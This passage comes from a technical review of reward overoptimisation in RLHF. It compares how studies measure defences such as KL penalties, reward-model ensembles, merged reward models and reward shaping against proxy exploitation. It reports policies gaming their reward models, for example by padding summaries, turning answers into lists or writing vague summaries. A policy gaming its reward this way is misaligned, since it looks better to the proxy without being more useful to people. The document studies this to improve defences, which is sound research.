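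| Runs matched at | KL without penalty | Gold without penalty | KL with penalty | Gold with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward 3.0 | 6.3 | 1.58 | 4.0 | 1.45 |
| Proxy reward 9.6 | 64 | 1.35 | 41 | 1.65 |
| KL of 20 nats | 20 | 1.79 | 20 | 1.79 |

At equal proxy reward, the penalised run always has the lower KL. It therefore has lower gold reward before the peak and higher gold reward well after it, even though both runs have the same gold reward at any given KL. Comparing at equal steps misleads in the same way, because the penalty slows the growth of KL. Only the comparison at equal KL shows someone choosing between the penalty and an earlier stop that the best available gold reward is 1.79 either way.

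The KL penalty may still be useful, because there is no need to pick the right stopping step if a run settles at a moderate KL. However, choosing the penalty coefficient is much the same problem.

The higher proxy reward is puzzling. If the penalised policy scores higher on the proxy at the same KL, it must be a different policy, and one would expect at least some of the extra score to carry over to gold reward. In an online discussion of the paper, Gao admitted he had no great answer. He guessed that penalised runs take many more steps to reach the same KL, and that the extra steps do something odd, perhaps exploiting the proxy further. If so, the effect could vanish with a good enough proxy. It must vanish in the limit of a perfect proxy, where any extra proxy reward is also extra gold reward.

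The paper warns about hyperparameters, and Gao added in the discussion that they had seen the same behaviour in other environments, but also some evidence that it doesn't occur with other hyperparameters. They also can't explain why PPO's built-in restraint on each update seems to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty.

Later authors have drawn opposite lessons from this result. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites it to support the view that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping at a KL threshold. Lambert writes that a higher penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given KL, though training may take more steps to reach that KL. Lambert's claim contradicts what Gao and colleagues measured, but it may still be true of other setups.

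### PPO and best-of-n on one axis

PPO used far more KL than best-of-$n$ for the same amount of optimisation, and its gold reward both rose and fell at higher KLs. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, although PPO started with a larger gap between the two rewards and then reached a higher peak gold reward.

Best-of-$n$ raises reward with little KL because it only selects for reward. If rewards are normally distributed, the best of 1,000 responses is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, at a KL of 5.9 nats. No policy with that KL can have an average reward more than 3.44 standard deviations above the original mean. PPO makes thousands of small updates, and each can also add KL by changing the policy in ways that affect neither the proxy nor the gold reward. This is why Gao and colleagues warn against using KL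 to compare the amount of optimisation between algorithms. At 10 nats, a PPO policy may have barely begun to exploit the proxy while a best-of-$n$ policy is already past its peak gold reward. That difference doesn't show that PPO is safer, because equal KL, like equal training steps, doesn't mean equal optimisation.

Comparing defences at equal KL is most reliable when a defence changes only the reward, as reward-model ensembles and length deductions do, and both runs use the same optimiser with the same settings. Both runs then waste KL in about the same way, so a difference in gold reward at equal KL mostly reflects the change in the reward. The match is still imperfect, because a noisy or nearly flat reward can lead to more aimless drift.

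Defences that change the optimiser or add a new regulariser are harder to judge. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* spreads the reward model's score over the tokens of a response, which gives the optimiser more detailed feedback. Its runs achieved more reward than ordinary RLHF at almost every KL. But this was the reward they trained on, and the KL-penalty test shows that it can increase without any increase in gold reward. By contrast, *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) varied the KL penalty for its own algorithm and for PPO, and the differences in reward at equal KL looked mostly like noise.

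Before testing a defence, an evaluator can check this by training both optimisers directly on the gold reward. Those runs have no proxy to exploit, so any difference between the curves comes from how the optimisers use KL.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) proposes a method that keeps the policy to responses resembling the reward model's training data. Its gold reward kept rising at KLs larger than those at which runs with a KL penalty had begun to fail. A later peak alone is ambiguous, because an optimiser that wasted half its KL would also peak later. But wasted KL only stretches the curve sideways, so it can't explain a defended run reaching a higher peak gold reward than the undefended run.

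## Defences followed through one training run

Reward-model ensembles suit a comparison at equal KL well because they change only the reward, and one study includes both KL curves and results at a fixed step.

### An ensemble experiment in full

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* repeats Gao and colleagues' experiment with open models. The policy is a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 10,000 demonstrations. The gold model has 7 billion parameters and comes from AlpacaFarm, a public testbed for RLHF. The policy writes two responses to each of 46,000 instructions, and the one with the higher gold score is labelled as preferred. A noisy version of the experiment reverses a quarter of these labels, because human labellers often disagree at about that rate. Proxy reward models with 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters trained on the labels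 reach 60–75% accuracy on held-out pairs.

Five proxies of the same size form an ensemble, and the experiment combines their scores in three ways:

- The *mean* ensemble uses the average score, $\bar r$.
- The *worst-case* ensemble uses the lowest score.
- The *uncertainty-weighted* ensemble uses $\bar r - \lambda v$, where $v$ is the variance of the five scores and $\lambda$ sets the price of disagreement.

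Suppose four of the five reward models score a response 2, and the fifth has a flaw that makes it score the response 7. All five give a second response 2.5. The first response has the higher mean, 3 to 2.5, so a policy trained on the mean could learn to exploit the faulty model. Using the lowest score instead ranks the second response higher, 2.5 to 2. With the uncertainty-weighted ensemble, the ranking depends on $\lambda$. The variance of the first response's scores is 4, so $\lambda = 0.5$ lowers its reward to 1.0, but $\lambda = 0.1$ lowers it only to 2.6, still above the second response's 2.5. If all five models had the flaw, none of the three methods would help.

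The best-of-$n$ results are the easiest to interpret because the paper's KL formula for them depends only on $n$, so a comparison at equal $n$ is also one at equal KL. With the 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles raised the final gold reward by about 30% without label noise and about 75% with it. Those percentages depend on where the gold scale has its zero, but win rates don't. With noisy labels, the uncertainty-weighted ensemble's responses beat those of single reward models 61% of the time for the smallest proxies, 58% for the middle size and 74% for the largest. The mean was the only ensemble that overoptimised, and it did so only with noisy labels.

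The PPO runs lasted 3,000 steps. Without a KL penalty, the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted ensembles still overoptimised, but less than single reward models, and they finished with more gold reward. Adding a penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped the overoptimisation without a notable loss in performance. Stopping it with a single reward model took a coefficient of 0.2, which significantly reduced gold reward.

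Taking the minimum of five scores shrinks the spread of the rewards, so a fixed coefficient has a stronger effect. This effect is far too small to explain why the ensembles need a coefficient about twenty times smaller. In the earlier illustration with independent errors, the spread fell only from 1.41 to 1.20, which is like raising the coefficient by 18%.

The variance among the five models also suggests that the ensembles work roughly as intended. With noisy labels, the variance grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean, as one would expect if the policy was finding responses that some of the models overrated. Under the uncertainty-weighted reward, with $\lambda = 0.1$, it grew by only about 20%.

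The sample answers are less encouraging. On a question about the airport closest to Seattle, the policy trained on a single reward model repeatedly outputs that the airport is "a major hub". The ensemble-trained policies produce shorter, more readable answers. However, the airport is about 14 miles south of the city, and one answer places it 43 miles away while another places it 70 miles east.

### The KL curves and the bar charts

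The paper plots gold reward against KL over the course of PPO runs and uses bar charts to show the final policy's gold reward. Worst-case and uncertainty-weighted ensembles achieve higher gold reward than single reward models at equal steps, and their gold reward also holds up better as KL increases. The equal-step comparison therefore gave the right answer about whether this defence works.

The size of the benefit is harder to establish. In the invented example, more than half of the effective defence's lead at step 1,000 came from having moved less. The bars could include a similar contribution, but readers can't subtract it because the paper doesn't list the KL of each final policy.

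One bar chart shows final gold reward at several penalty coefficients. The conservative ensembles (worst-case and uncertainty-weighted) match or beat single reward models at every coefficient, with the clearest advantage at small ones. This hints that the ensembles have a better KL curve, since a strong penalty keeps every policy at low KL, where the curves for good and bad rewards lie close together. But a defence that only slowed the policy down could produce the same pattern, because the undefended run goes furthest past its peak under a weak penalty.

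For each method, the main KL plot uses the penalty coefficient that gave the best final gold reward. With noisy labels, this was 0.1 for the mean ensemble and 0.01 for everything else, so the mean ensemble's curve differs from the others in both its reward and its penalty. If Gao and colleagues are right that the penalty doesn't change gold reward at a given KL, this affects only how far each curve extends; otherwise, the curves mix the effects of the reward and the penalty. The comparison also still depends on equal training steps, because the runs in the plot were selected by their score at step 3,000.

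A second plot is better evidence because it avoids this problem. None of its runs use a penalty, so they differ only in their reward, and the two conservative ensembles still overoptimise less.

Runs with the largest proxies lasted 6,000 steps instead of 3,000 to make up for slower optimisation. This was a sensible, informal attempt to compare policies that had moved similar distances, but it means that the chart of gold reward by proxy size compares runs of different lengths. The extra 3,000 steps could account for part of any improvement from 44 million to 1.3 billion parameters, or they could have lowered gold reward for the single reward models.

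Readers can check the bars for the three proxy sizes against KL curves, but the charts that vary the amount of training data, the number of reward models and $\lambda$ have no matching KL curves for the ensembles. In these charts, ensembles appear to help at every amount of data, and four models appear to do about as well as five but noticeably better than three. These results are at equal training steps, and it is unknown whether they would hold at equal KL.

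### Cheaper ensembles

An ensemble of five reward models needs five times the memory and computation of a single model to score each response. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, tested a version that needs less of both. Their reward model has one shared network with three small output layers, or *heads*. Each head scores the response, and the policy trains on the lowest score. They compared this method with ordinary PPO and with an ensemble of three separate reward models. The policy and proxy reward models had 1.3 billion parameters each, the gold reward model had 6.7 billion, and each method ran for 15 epochs with three seeds.

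On a plot of reward against KL, ordinary PPO showed the usual rise and fall in gold reward, which the multi-head model largely avoided. The multi-head model and the full ensemble reached similar gold reward. Finding no difference at equal KL is more informative than finding none at equal training steps, where a faster but worse reward could happen to tie with a slower but better one.

Some details weaken the comparison. Ahmed and colleagues compared the multi-head model with PPO and with the full ensemble in separate figures because the rewards had different scales. They trained each member of the full ensemble for three epochs but the multi-head model for only one, so the two differed in training as well as architecture. They used three heads because, they said, earlier work had found no gain from four or five. However, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, which they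 cite for this, reports a noticeable gap between three and four.

*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) goes further and produces a single ordinary reward model. Fu and Xue copy parts of a fine-tuned language model into eight *experts*, subnetworks that can specialise in different kinds of prompt. One expert processes every token, and a router chooses which of the other seven also process it. After training the model on human preferences, they average the experts' weights into one network, with the always-active expert contributing three quarters of the average. The merged model scores responses as fast as a normal reward model, while an ensemble of four takes about four times as long.

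They ran PPO for 3,000 steps with a penalty coefficient of 0.01, taken from the ensemble experiment, and compared methods by training step. With a normal reward model, gold reward rose early and then collapsed. With the merged models, it peaked higher and then declined, but was still much higher at the end than with the normal one.

The height of a peak doesn't depend on the horizontal axis, so the merged models' higher peak gold reward is some evidence that they are harder to exploit. The gap at step 3,000 is weaker evidence, because slower policy movement could explain part of it. Fu and Xue shifted each reward so that it started at zero but don't mention putting the rewards on a common scale, so a coefficient of 0.01 may have restrained some policies more than others.

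In two of their comparisons, the ranking depends on which checkpoint one looks at:

- With six routed experts active per token, the merged model reached a higher peak than an unmerged version but then declined, while the unmerged version's gold reward generally kept rising.
- With the always-active expert's weight at 0.75, gold reward reached the highest value of any setting and then fell. A weight of 0.5 gave the highest gold reward at step 3,000.

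A curve that is still rising at step 3,000 may reflect a more robust reward or a policy that is changing more slowly. KL measurements at a few checkpoints would help distinguish the two, but Fu and Xue report none.

Their gold model also differs from the usual design, in which the gold model labels the proxies' training data. Theirs is a 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same human preferences as the proxies, so it probably shares more of the proxies' errors. The gold reward can't reveal these shared errors.

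### Staying close to the reward model's data

The behaviour-supported method trains the proxy both to score responses and to predict the next token in its preference data. During PPO, whenever the policy picks a token that the proxy predicts with near-zero probability, the method assigns that choice the lowest possible value. In theory, this doesn't change the value of choices that the data supports.

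*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* gives a good reason to look at such tokens. The proxy agreed with the gold model 75.9% of the time when both responses in a pair contained only supported tokens, but only 58.1% of the time for responses with unsupported tokens, which is not far above chance. The share of responses with unsupported tokens grew during ordinary training.

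The experiments use a 7-billion-parameter policy, an 8-billion-parameter gold model and three sizes of proxy. The main plots compare the new method with five others, including two ensembles of four reward models, over the course of training. The new method achieves the highest gold reward with every proxy, and that maximum would be the same if reward were plotted against KL. The plot against KL includes only the new method and runs with various KL penalties. The results are therefore evidence that the method beats KL penalties at equal KL, but they don't show how it compares with ensembles at equal KL.

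### Stopping at the peak

A comparison between two runs also depends on where each run stops. The most generous choice is to stop each run at its own peak gold reward, which is usually possible only in an experiment.

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* shows how much difference this can make. The paper proposes Preference As Reward (PAR), which replaces the reward model's score $r$ with

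$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\big(r - r_{\text{ref}}^{m}\big),$$

where $r_{\text{ref}}^{1}, \dots, r_{\text{ref}}^{M}$ are the scores of $M$ responses from the initial policy. This is the probability, according to the reward model, that a labeller would prefer the new response to one of the old ones. It can never exceed 1. The default is ten reference responses, though one worked about as well.

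The paper compares PAR with ordinary PPO and seven other defences on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. It evaluates each policy every tenth of an epoch, which gives ten checkpoints per method. The table shows length-corrected win rates against the initial policy on AlpacaEval 2.0, a public set of prompts. Another language model judges the responses.

| Method | After one epoch (%) | Best checkpoint (%) |
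|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 0.1 | 70.5 |
| ODIN | 0.0 | 69.0 |
| Log-sigmoid reward | 47.6 | 72.2 |
| Averaged reward-model weights (WARM) | 60.7 | 70.0 |
| Rescaling to a 0–1 range (Minmax) | 67.0 | 69.0 |
| PAR | 70.8 | 69.4 |

After one epoch, PAR appears to do very well and ordinary PPO very badly. When each method is judged at its best checkpoint, however, ordinary PPO scores slightly higher than PAR, and all nine methods are within about 3 points of each other. The paper acknowledges that PAR doesn't improve peak performance, but claims that it gives developers a longer window in which to stop training.

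A longer window is useful, but the slow defence in the invented example also provided one. PAR flattens the reward as scores rise, so it may keep the policy from moving as far in one epoch. Or it may change what the policy learns, so that quality holds up at KLs where ordinary PPO has already collapsed. The training curves show progress through the epoch instead of KL, so they can't separate these explanations. Measuring KL at the same ten checkpoints could. When the paper extended training to two epochs, PAR kept its high win rate while WARM and Minmax deteriorated. This favours PAR, but PAR may still only have slowed the policy's movement.

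### Picking the best checkpoint inflates the score

Measurements of gold reward are noisy, so the checkpoint with the highest measured score has probably been scored too high. Suppose ten checkpoints have the same true gold reward, and each measurement has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, so the highest measured score is about 0.15 too high on average. With three checkpoints the average error is 0.08, and with a hundred it is 0.25.

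This can favour a defence that doesn't improve quality. Suppose a defended run has a flat curve with ten checkpoints near the top, and an undefended run has a sharp peak with only three. If both have the same true maximum, the defended run will tend to score about 0.07 higher. Saving more checkpoints from one run than from the other has a similar effect.

The remedy is to choose the checkpoint with one set of prompts and report its score on another. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* does this for the table above. It chose each best checkpoint by its win rate on 256 test prompts, then evaluated that checkpoint on the public benchmarks. A win rate of 70% on 256 prompts has a standard error of almost 3 points, so picking the best of ten equal checkpoints could have inflated the test figure by more than 4 points if the errors were independent. (They probably weren't, since every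 checkpoint answered the same prompts, and errors in common don't affect the choice.)

Separate prompts remove the inflation but don't guarantee that the best checkpoint was chosen. PAR's last checkpoint scored 70.8% on AlpacaEval, while the one chosen as "best" scored 69.4%.

The same bias arises when researchers choose a hyperparameter value by its final score, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* did with the KL coefficient. If five coefficients were equally good and the noise were again 0.1, the chosen one's score would be 0.12 too high on average. Using the same procedure for every method makes the comparison fairer, but the scores are still biased upward.

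### Stopping at a KL limit

A developer without a gold reward can decide in advance to stop training at a fixed KL value. This prevents anyone from choosing a flattering checkpoint afterwards, but the right limit depends on the defence. The next table uses the curve $d(1 - b\ln d)$ to show three of the invented runs, each stopped at 20 nats, however many steps that takes.

| Run | Peak gold reward | KL at peak | Gold reward at 20 nats |
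|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1.79 | 20 | 1.79 |
| Harmful | 1.36 | 7 | 1.12 |
| Effective | 3.09 | 106 | 2.46 |

The KL limit is ideal for the undefended run, and comparing all three runs at that limit ranks them correctly. But the limit stops the run with the effective defence long before its peak, so the defence's measured advantage is 0.67 instead of 1.30. A defence that makes the reward more reliable lets the policy move further from its starting point, so someone who adopts the defence but keeps the old limit will miss part of the benefit. An experimenter can avoid this by reporting the comparison at several limits.

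Another problem with KL limits is that KL can pass the limit and later fall back below it. The hook-shaped run in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* is an example. In that run, GPT-2 was trained with a KL penalty to write positive film reviews.

Suppose a developer stops any run whose KL exceeds 10 nats, and one run passes that limit at step 200, when its gold reward is 1.0. Without the limit, KL would have peaked at 14 nats and then settled at 8, with a gold reward of 1.5. The developer has therefore stopped a run that would have ended within the limit and with a higher gold reward. The film-review experiment doesn't show whether such a loss occurred, because its plot shows only the reward used in training.

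One solution is to apply the limit only to the final policy. The developer lets the run finish, then keeps the latest checkpoint with a KL below the limit. This uses more compute than stopping early, and has no benefit if KL never comes back down. As a compromise that uses less compute, the developer can stop the run once KL has exceeded the limit at several evaluations in a row.

*Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses a different rule, which ends a trial when KL grows by more than a set fraction at each of several consecutive steps. The rule is meant to abandon unstable settings early in a hyperparameter search. It seems well suited to that, but it wouldn't prevent overoptimisation. If KL grows with the square of the number of steps, its growth at step $t$ is about $2/t$ of its current value, whatever the speed of the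 run. At step 100 that is 2% for both the undefended run and the slow one. The percentage keeps falling while KL keeps rising, so the rule, which detects sudden jumps, misses a steady drift past the peak.

### Stopping by the proxy reward

Developers always have the proxy reward, so a stopping rule based on it would be convenient. In the Gemma experiment, hacking began under ordinary PPO and three of the other methods when the proxy reward reached about 6.0. PAR and Minmax stayed below that level for the whole epoch and showed no hacking. This suggests a simple rule of stopping before the proxy reward reaches 6.

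The threshold won't transfer to other reward models, since their zero points and scales are arbitrary. Each reward model needs its own, found by tracking a better measure of quality, which in this case was the win rate. The rule could then save effort in later runs with the same reward model, as long as the policy hacks it in the same way.

A threshold expressed as a probability doesn't depend on the zero point. The same paper compared the reward model's predicted probability of beating an initial response with the actual win rate. For methods that only reshape the reward, the two agreed fairly well until the predicted probability passed about 0.8, and then the win rate suddenly fell. They didn't agree for methods that change the reward model itself, such as ODIN, so this threshold wouldn't work for those methods.

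A baseline in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* also provides direct evidence against relying on proxy reward alone. The baseline, constrained PPO, first identifies the proxy reward at which overoptimisation seems to start and then keeps the policy from exceeding it. Proxy reward stayed near the threshold, but gold reward kept changing. Many different policies can have the same average proxy reward, and training can move from one to another.

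The same difficulty affects comparisons between defences. Gao and colleagues found that runs with a KL penalty had higher proxy reward at the same KL, so a fixed proxy threshold stops them at a lower KL. In the invented version of that test, the undefended run peaks at a proxy reward of 5.4. Stopping the penalised run at the same proxy reward would leave it at 13 nats instead of 20, with a gold reward of 1.76 instead of 1.79. The loss is tiny because the curve is flat near its peak, but it would be larger for a defence that moved the peak a long way.

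Other signals might give a better warning. The number of unsupported tokens rose sharply when conventional methods overoptimised, and disagreement within an ensemble grew when the policy trained on the ensemble's mean reward. A developer could monitor either signal without a gold reward, although neither paper tests its signal as a stopping rule. Either signal is probably much less informative once the policy trains to keep it low. For instance, low disagreement under an uncertainty-weighted reward may mean that the responses are good or that all the reward models are making the same mistake.

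A reward model's performance on held-out data doesn't help much either in predicting whether a policy will overoptimise it. In the ensemble experiment, validation loss varied only slightly among the five reward models, and the one with the highest loss was not overoptimised, while some with lower losses were.

### Do ensembles remove the need to stop?

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* makes a stronger claim than the ones above, concluding that ensembles remove the need for early stopping. It extended some PPO runs from 3,000 steps to 10,000, with the 44-million-parameter proxies and noisy labels, and the ensembles' gold reward remained stable. It also concludes that performance would apparently stay close to optimal however far the model was optimised.

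These runs all used a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01. In the same paper's runs without the penalty, ensembles did overoptimise within 3,000 steps. The long runs are therefore evidence about ensembles combined with a penalty.

The number of steps also doesn't measure how far the policy moved from its starting point. With a penalty, KL tends to level off, and extra steps then change very little. The learning rate also decayed, apparently to a tenth of its starting value. If KL barely grew between steps 3,000 and 10,000, the last 7,000 steps tested the stability of the optimiser more than the reliability of the ensemble. At a coefficient of 0.01, a KL of 100 nats subtracts one point from the reward, so the penalty may well have been strong enough to limit how far the policy moved.

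The paper also relied on gold reward to choose that coefficient, and a developer without gold reward would have to guess. An ensemble may make the guess easier to get right, because a small penalty was enough, but the developer would still be guessing how far to let the policy move.

The behaviour-supported experiments provide similar evidence from another setting. They used ensembles of four reward models with a much larger policy, and the paper reports that the ensembles still had trouble with overoptimisation. It attributes this to responses so unlike the training data that several reward models may overrate them together. A longer run gives the policy more time to find such responses.

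A fairer test of the claim would remove the KL penalty, or lower it until KL kept growing, and then train one policy against the ensemble and another against a single reward model until both reached the same high KL. If gold reward stayed flat with the ensemble but fell with the single model, developers using the ensemble could reasonably stop worrying about when to end training, at least up to that KL.

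## Defences compared as frontiers of many runs

The ensemble experiments in the previous section followed individual runs through training. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, object to using such runs to compare rewards at equal KL. A policy measured at 10 nats partway through a run is still changing, and longer training might find a different policy, also at 10 nats, with a higher reward. If one defence's mid-run policies fall further short of the best available than another's, the two curves will differ for a reason unrelated to hacking.

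An alternative is to train many policies with different KL penalties, each roughly to convergence, and plot only the end points. Stronger penalties produce points at lower KL. The best gold reward at each KL forms the frontier.

Theory supports this design. A run that fully converges ends at the tilted policy, which depends on the reward and the coefficient $\beta$ but not on the learning rate or the number of steps, so training speed does not affect the comparison between converged runs.

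However, longer training might improve only the proxy reward, not the gold reward. In Gao and colleagues' KL-penalty test, the penalised runs' KL grew more slowly and their proxy reward was higher at any given KL, which is largely consistent with the objection, but their gold reward was no higher. So a mid-run policy can be under-trained on the proxy without losing any gold reward. Frontiers also take more compute, since ten points require ten runs instead of ten checkpoints from one run. A developer who stops runs early will get a mid-run policy, so the training-run curve is more relevant to them.

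### Twenty-five reward models for each task

Eisenstein and colleagues used the frontier design to test whether ensembles work better when their members differ more. They pretrained T5, a Google language model, five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five runs differed only in their random seed, which affects the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times to predict rewards, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

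This allows two kinds of five-member ensemble. The members of a *pretrain ensemble* come from five different pretraining runs. The members of a *finetune ensemble* share one pretraining run and differ only in their fine-tuning seed.

The 25 reward models have similar accuracy on held-out pairs. The largest ones for summarising Reddit posts averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Their scores differ much more on responses that one of them has selected. When a 3-billion-parameter model selected the best of 64 summaries, its average score was 2.21 higher for the selected summaries than for unselected ones. On the same summaries, the gain was 89% as large when scored by models from the same pretraining run, and 76% as large when scored by models from other runs. Reward models that share a pretraining run therefore share many errors, which an ensemble of them will miss.

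Preference training determines only the differences between scores, so one member of the ensemble might score every response to a prompt so low that its score is always the minimum, however good the response. To make the scores suitable for combining, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small term to the training loss that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

The preference labels came from people rather than a gold model. For gold reward, the study used a T5 reward model larger than the proxies, which reached 79.5% accuracy on the summaries. Because this model was trained on the same preferences as the proxies, it could share their mistakes. The study therefore also used PaLM 2 Large, a general language model that had not been trained on the preference data. PaLM 2 Large compared each response with one from the initial policy eight times in each order, and the majority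 verdict counted.

### What the frontiers showed

The best-of-$n$ results again compare methods at practically equal KL. With 64 summaries per prompt (about 3.2 nats) and the largest proxies, the large T5 model preferred the selected summary over the initial policy's in 85.3% of comparisons for single reward models, 87.3% for finetune ensembles and 90.0% for pretrain ensembles. Both kinds of ensemble used the mean score.

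For PPO, they trained policies with five coefficients on the summaries, from 0.01 to 0.5, and with up to seven on a set of dialogues with a helpful assistant. At equal KL, pretrain ensembles consistently had higher gold reward than finetune ensembles and single models. The next table gives each method's highest gold reward across all coefficients. The ensembles use the median score.

| Task and proxy size | Single model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
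|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | −0.40 | −0.38 | −0.32 |
| Summaries, 770 million | 1.51 | 1.60 | 2.01 |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 1.73 | 2.21 | 2.43 |
| Dialogue, 220 million | 1.43 | 1.49 | 1.66 |
| Dialogue, 770 million | 1.83 | 2.09 | 2.38 |
| Dialogue, 3 billion | 2.32 | 2.47 | 2.61 |

The methods rank in the same order in every row. For the largest proxies on summaries, all three did best with the weakest penalty tested, so their true peaks may be higher.

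Comparing the methods at the same small penalty coefficient would have exaggerated the ensemble's benefit. On the dialogue task with the smallest proxies and a coefficient of 0.025, the single model had a gold reward of −0.35 and the pretrain ensemble 1.17, a lead of about 1.5. When each method uses its best coefficient, the lead is 0.23. Most of the 1.5 gap comes from running the single model far past its peak. A strong penalty has the opposite effect, and at a coefficient of 0.5 the three methods are within 0.02 of one another on the summary task with the largest proxies.

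These results are more pessimistic than the claim in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that ensembles remove the need for early stopping. Gold reward fell at high KL for many finetune ensembles, and for pretrain ensembles when the proxies were small. Evaluation with PaLM 2 showed more hacking than evaluation with the large T5 model, with win rates that dropped as KL grew. This suggests that an evaluator trained on the proxies' own data makes every method look safer than it is.

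These frontiers don't fully remove the effect of training length. Every run lasted 20,000 steps regardless of its KL coefficient, which Eisenstein and colleagues describe as training roughly to convergence. A policy with a weak penalty moves further from the reference policy before it converges, so the points at high KL are the most likely to be under-trained. They also used only the last checkpoint of each run, so the frontiers would leave out any better policy from earlier in training.

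Pretrain ensembles also take a lot of compute to build. WARM reduces the compute needed for scoring by averaging the weights of several reward models into one, but Eisenstein and colleagues note that it has only been applied to models that share a pretraining run. Extending it to pretrain ensembles would be hard, because networks that start from different random weights generally can't be averaged into one that works. The WARM results in the previous section come from a comparison by training time, so they can't be used to tell whether WARM improves the frontier.

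### Hacks that all the members shared

Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for habits that the trained policies had and the preference data did not. They found five that pretrain ensembles failed to prevent:

- On dialogues, about half the answers became lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the data.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length, and the longest passage they had in common with the post doubled too.
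- On a third task, which rewards summaries for being consistent with a news article, the summaries became very short and left out numbers. A summary that asserts little is rarely wrong.

In all these cases, all the members rewarded the habit, so the ensemble had no disagreement to act on. On the news task, ensembles hardly improved the frontier, and sharing a pretraining run made little difference. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that every reward model there led to the same simple trick.

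They plotted these habits against training steps for one coefficient per task, which is enough to show that ensembles don't prevent the habits. Determining whether an ensemble-trained policy pads its summaries less than a policy trained on a single reward model at the same KL would require the same statistics for the end points of the sweep.

### How to read a frontier

Suppose four runs without a defence end with gold rewards of 0.70 at 3 nats of KL divergence, 1.20 at 10, 1.60 at 30 and 1.30 at 60. Three runs with a defence end at 5, 20 and 40 nats. The third column of the table gives the undefended reward at each of those three distances, using linear interpolation between neighbouring points.

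| KL of defended run (nats) | Defended gold reward | Undefended, same KL | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.84 | −0.04 |
| 20 | 1.35 | 1.40 | −0.05 |
| 40 | 1.75 | 1.50 | +0.25 |

One policy *dominates* another if it has at least as much gold reward and no more KL, and is strictly better on one of the two. No single undefended policy dominates the defended one at 20 nats, because the policy at 10 nats has less gold reward and the policy at 30 nats has more KL. But a developer could mix these two undefended policies by flipping a coin for each response to choose which one to use. The mixture's average gold reward would be 1.40. Its KL would be at most 20 nats, the average of the two KLs, and no more than $\ln 2 = 0.69$ nats below that. The mixture therefore dominates the defended policy.

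It makes sense to draw straight lines between end points on a plot against KL, because some policy can always reach every point on them. This isn't guaranteed for straight lines on a plot against the square root of KL. At 20 nats, such a line would give 1.43, which might not be attainable.

The defence leads by 0.25 at exactly 40 nats. If the policy only has to stay within 40 nats, the lead is 0.15, because the undefended policy scores higher at 30 nats (1.60) than at 40.

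The two frontiers cross, so neither method is better at every KL. Linear interpolation puts the crossing at about 32 nats, but no defended run ended between 20 and 40, so the real crossing could be anywhere in that gap. A few more runs with intermediate coefficients would locate it. The undefended frontier drops near 60 nats, but no defended run ended near there, so the defence's performance at that KL is unknown.

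A frontier also depends on how thoroughly the settings were searched. The lines above are a lower limit on what undefended training can do, since an untried coefficient or learning rate might do better. Picking the best of many noisy runs also inflates the score, just as picking the best checkpoint does, so a new method tuned over twenty settings has an advantage over a baseline tuned over five.

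### When the vertical axis is proxy reward

Many published frontiers plot the training reward against KL divergence. They show how much of this proxy reward an algorithm gains for a given KL, but they don't measure how much it hacks.

The comparison with PPO in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, mentioned earlier, is of this kind. The paper's algorithm, KLQ, trains the model to predict how much reward, minus the KL penalty, will follow each possible next token, and derives the policy directly from those predictions. The experiments used a 1-billion-parameter policy on Reddit summaries and dialogues. The paper plots the final score from the training reward model on held-out prompts against KL for a range of penalty coefficients.

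The two smoothed curves are very similar, and both dip in places as KL grows. The best attainable proxy reward can't fall as KL increases, so apart from differences between training and held-out prompts, a dip must come from noise or incomplete training. When the dips in a single method's curve are as large as the gap between the methods, the gap is not evidence that either method is better. The study had too little computing power for many repeated runs. Its default settings came from a PPO implementation, which if anything favours PPO.

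A second test in the same paper gave a different answer. GPT-4o mini compared the two algorithms' responses to 32 prompts per task, in both orders, and preferred KLQ's at every coefficient. With 64 judgements per coefficient, an 80% confidence interval is about 8 points either way even if the judgements are independent, which the two judgements of each pair are not. The test also matched policies by coefficient instead of KL. KLQ may produce better text at the same proxy reward and KL, or its policies may have ended at KLs where the judge rated text higher. Having the judge compare each run's final policy with a common opponent, then plotting win rate against KL, would distinguish these explanations.

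### Resetting the reference policy

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) does plot gold reward on the vertical axis, in a summarisation experiment that tests *reference resets*. These resets periodically make the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty. The gold reward came from a published 8-billion-parameter reward model, which also labelled about 278,000 pairs for training the proxies.

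In theory, resets should make no difference to the frontier. If every stage between resets converges, each multiplies the probability of a response by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales. After $k$ stages,

$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(k\,r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

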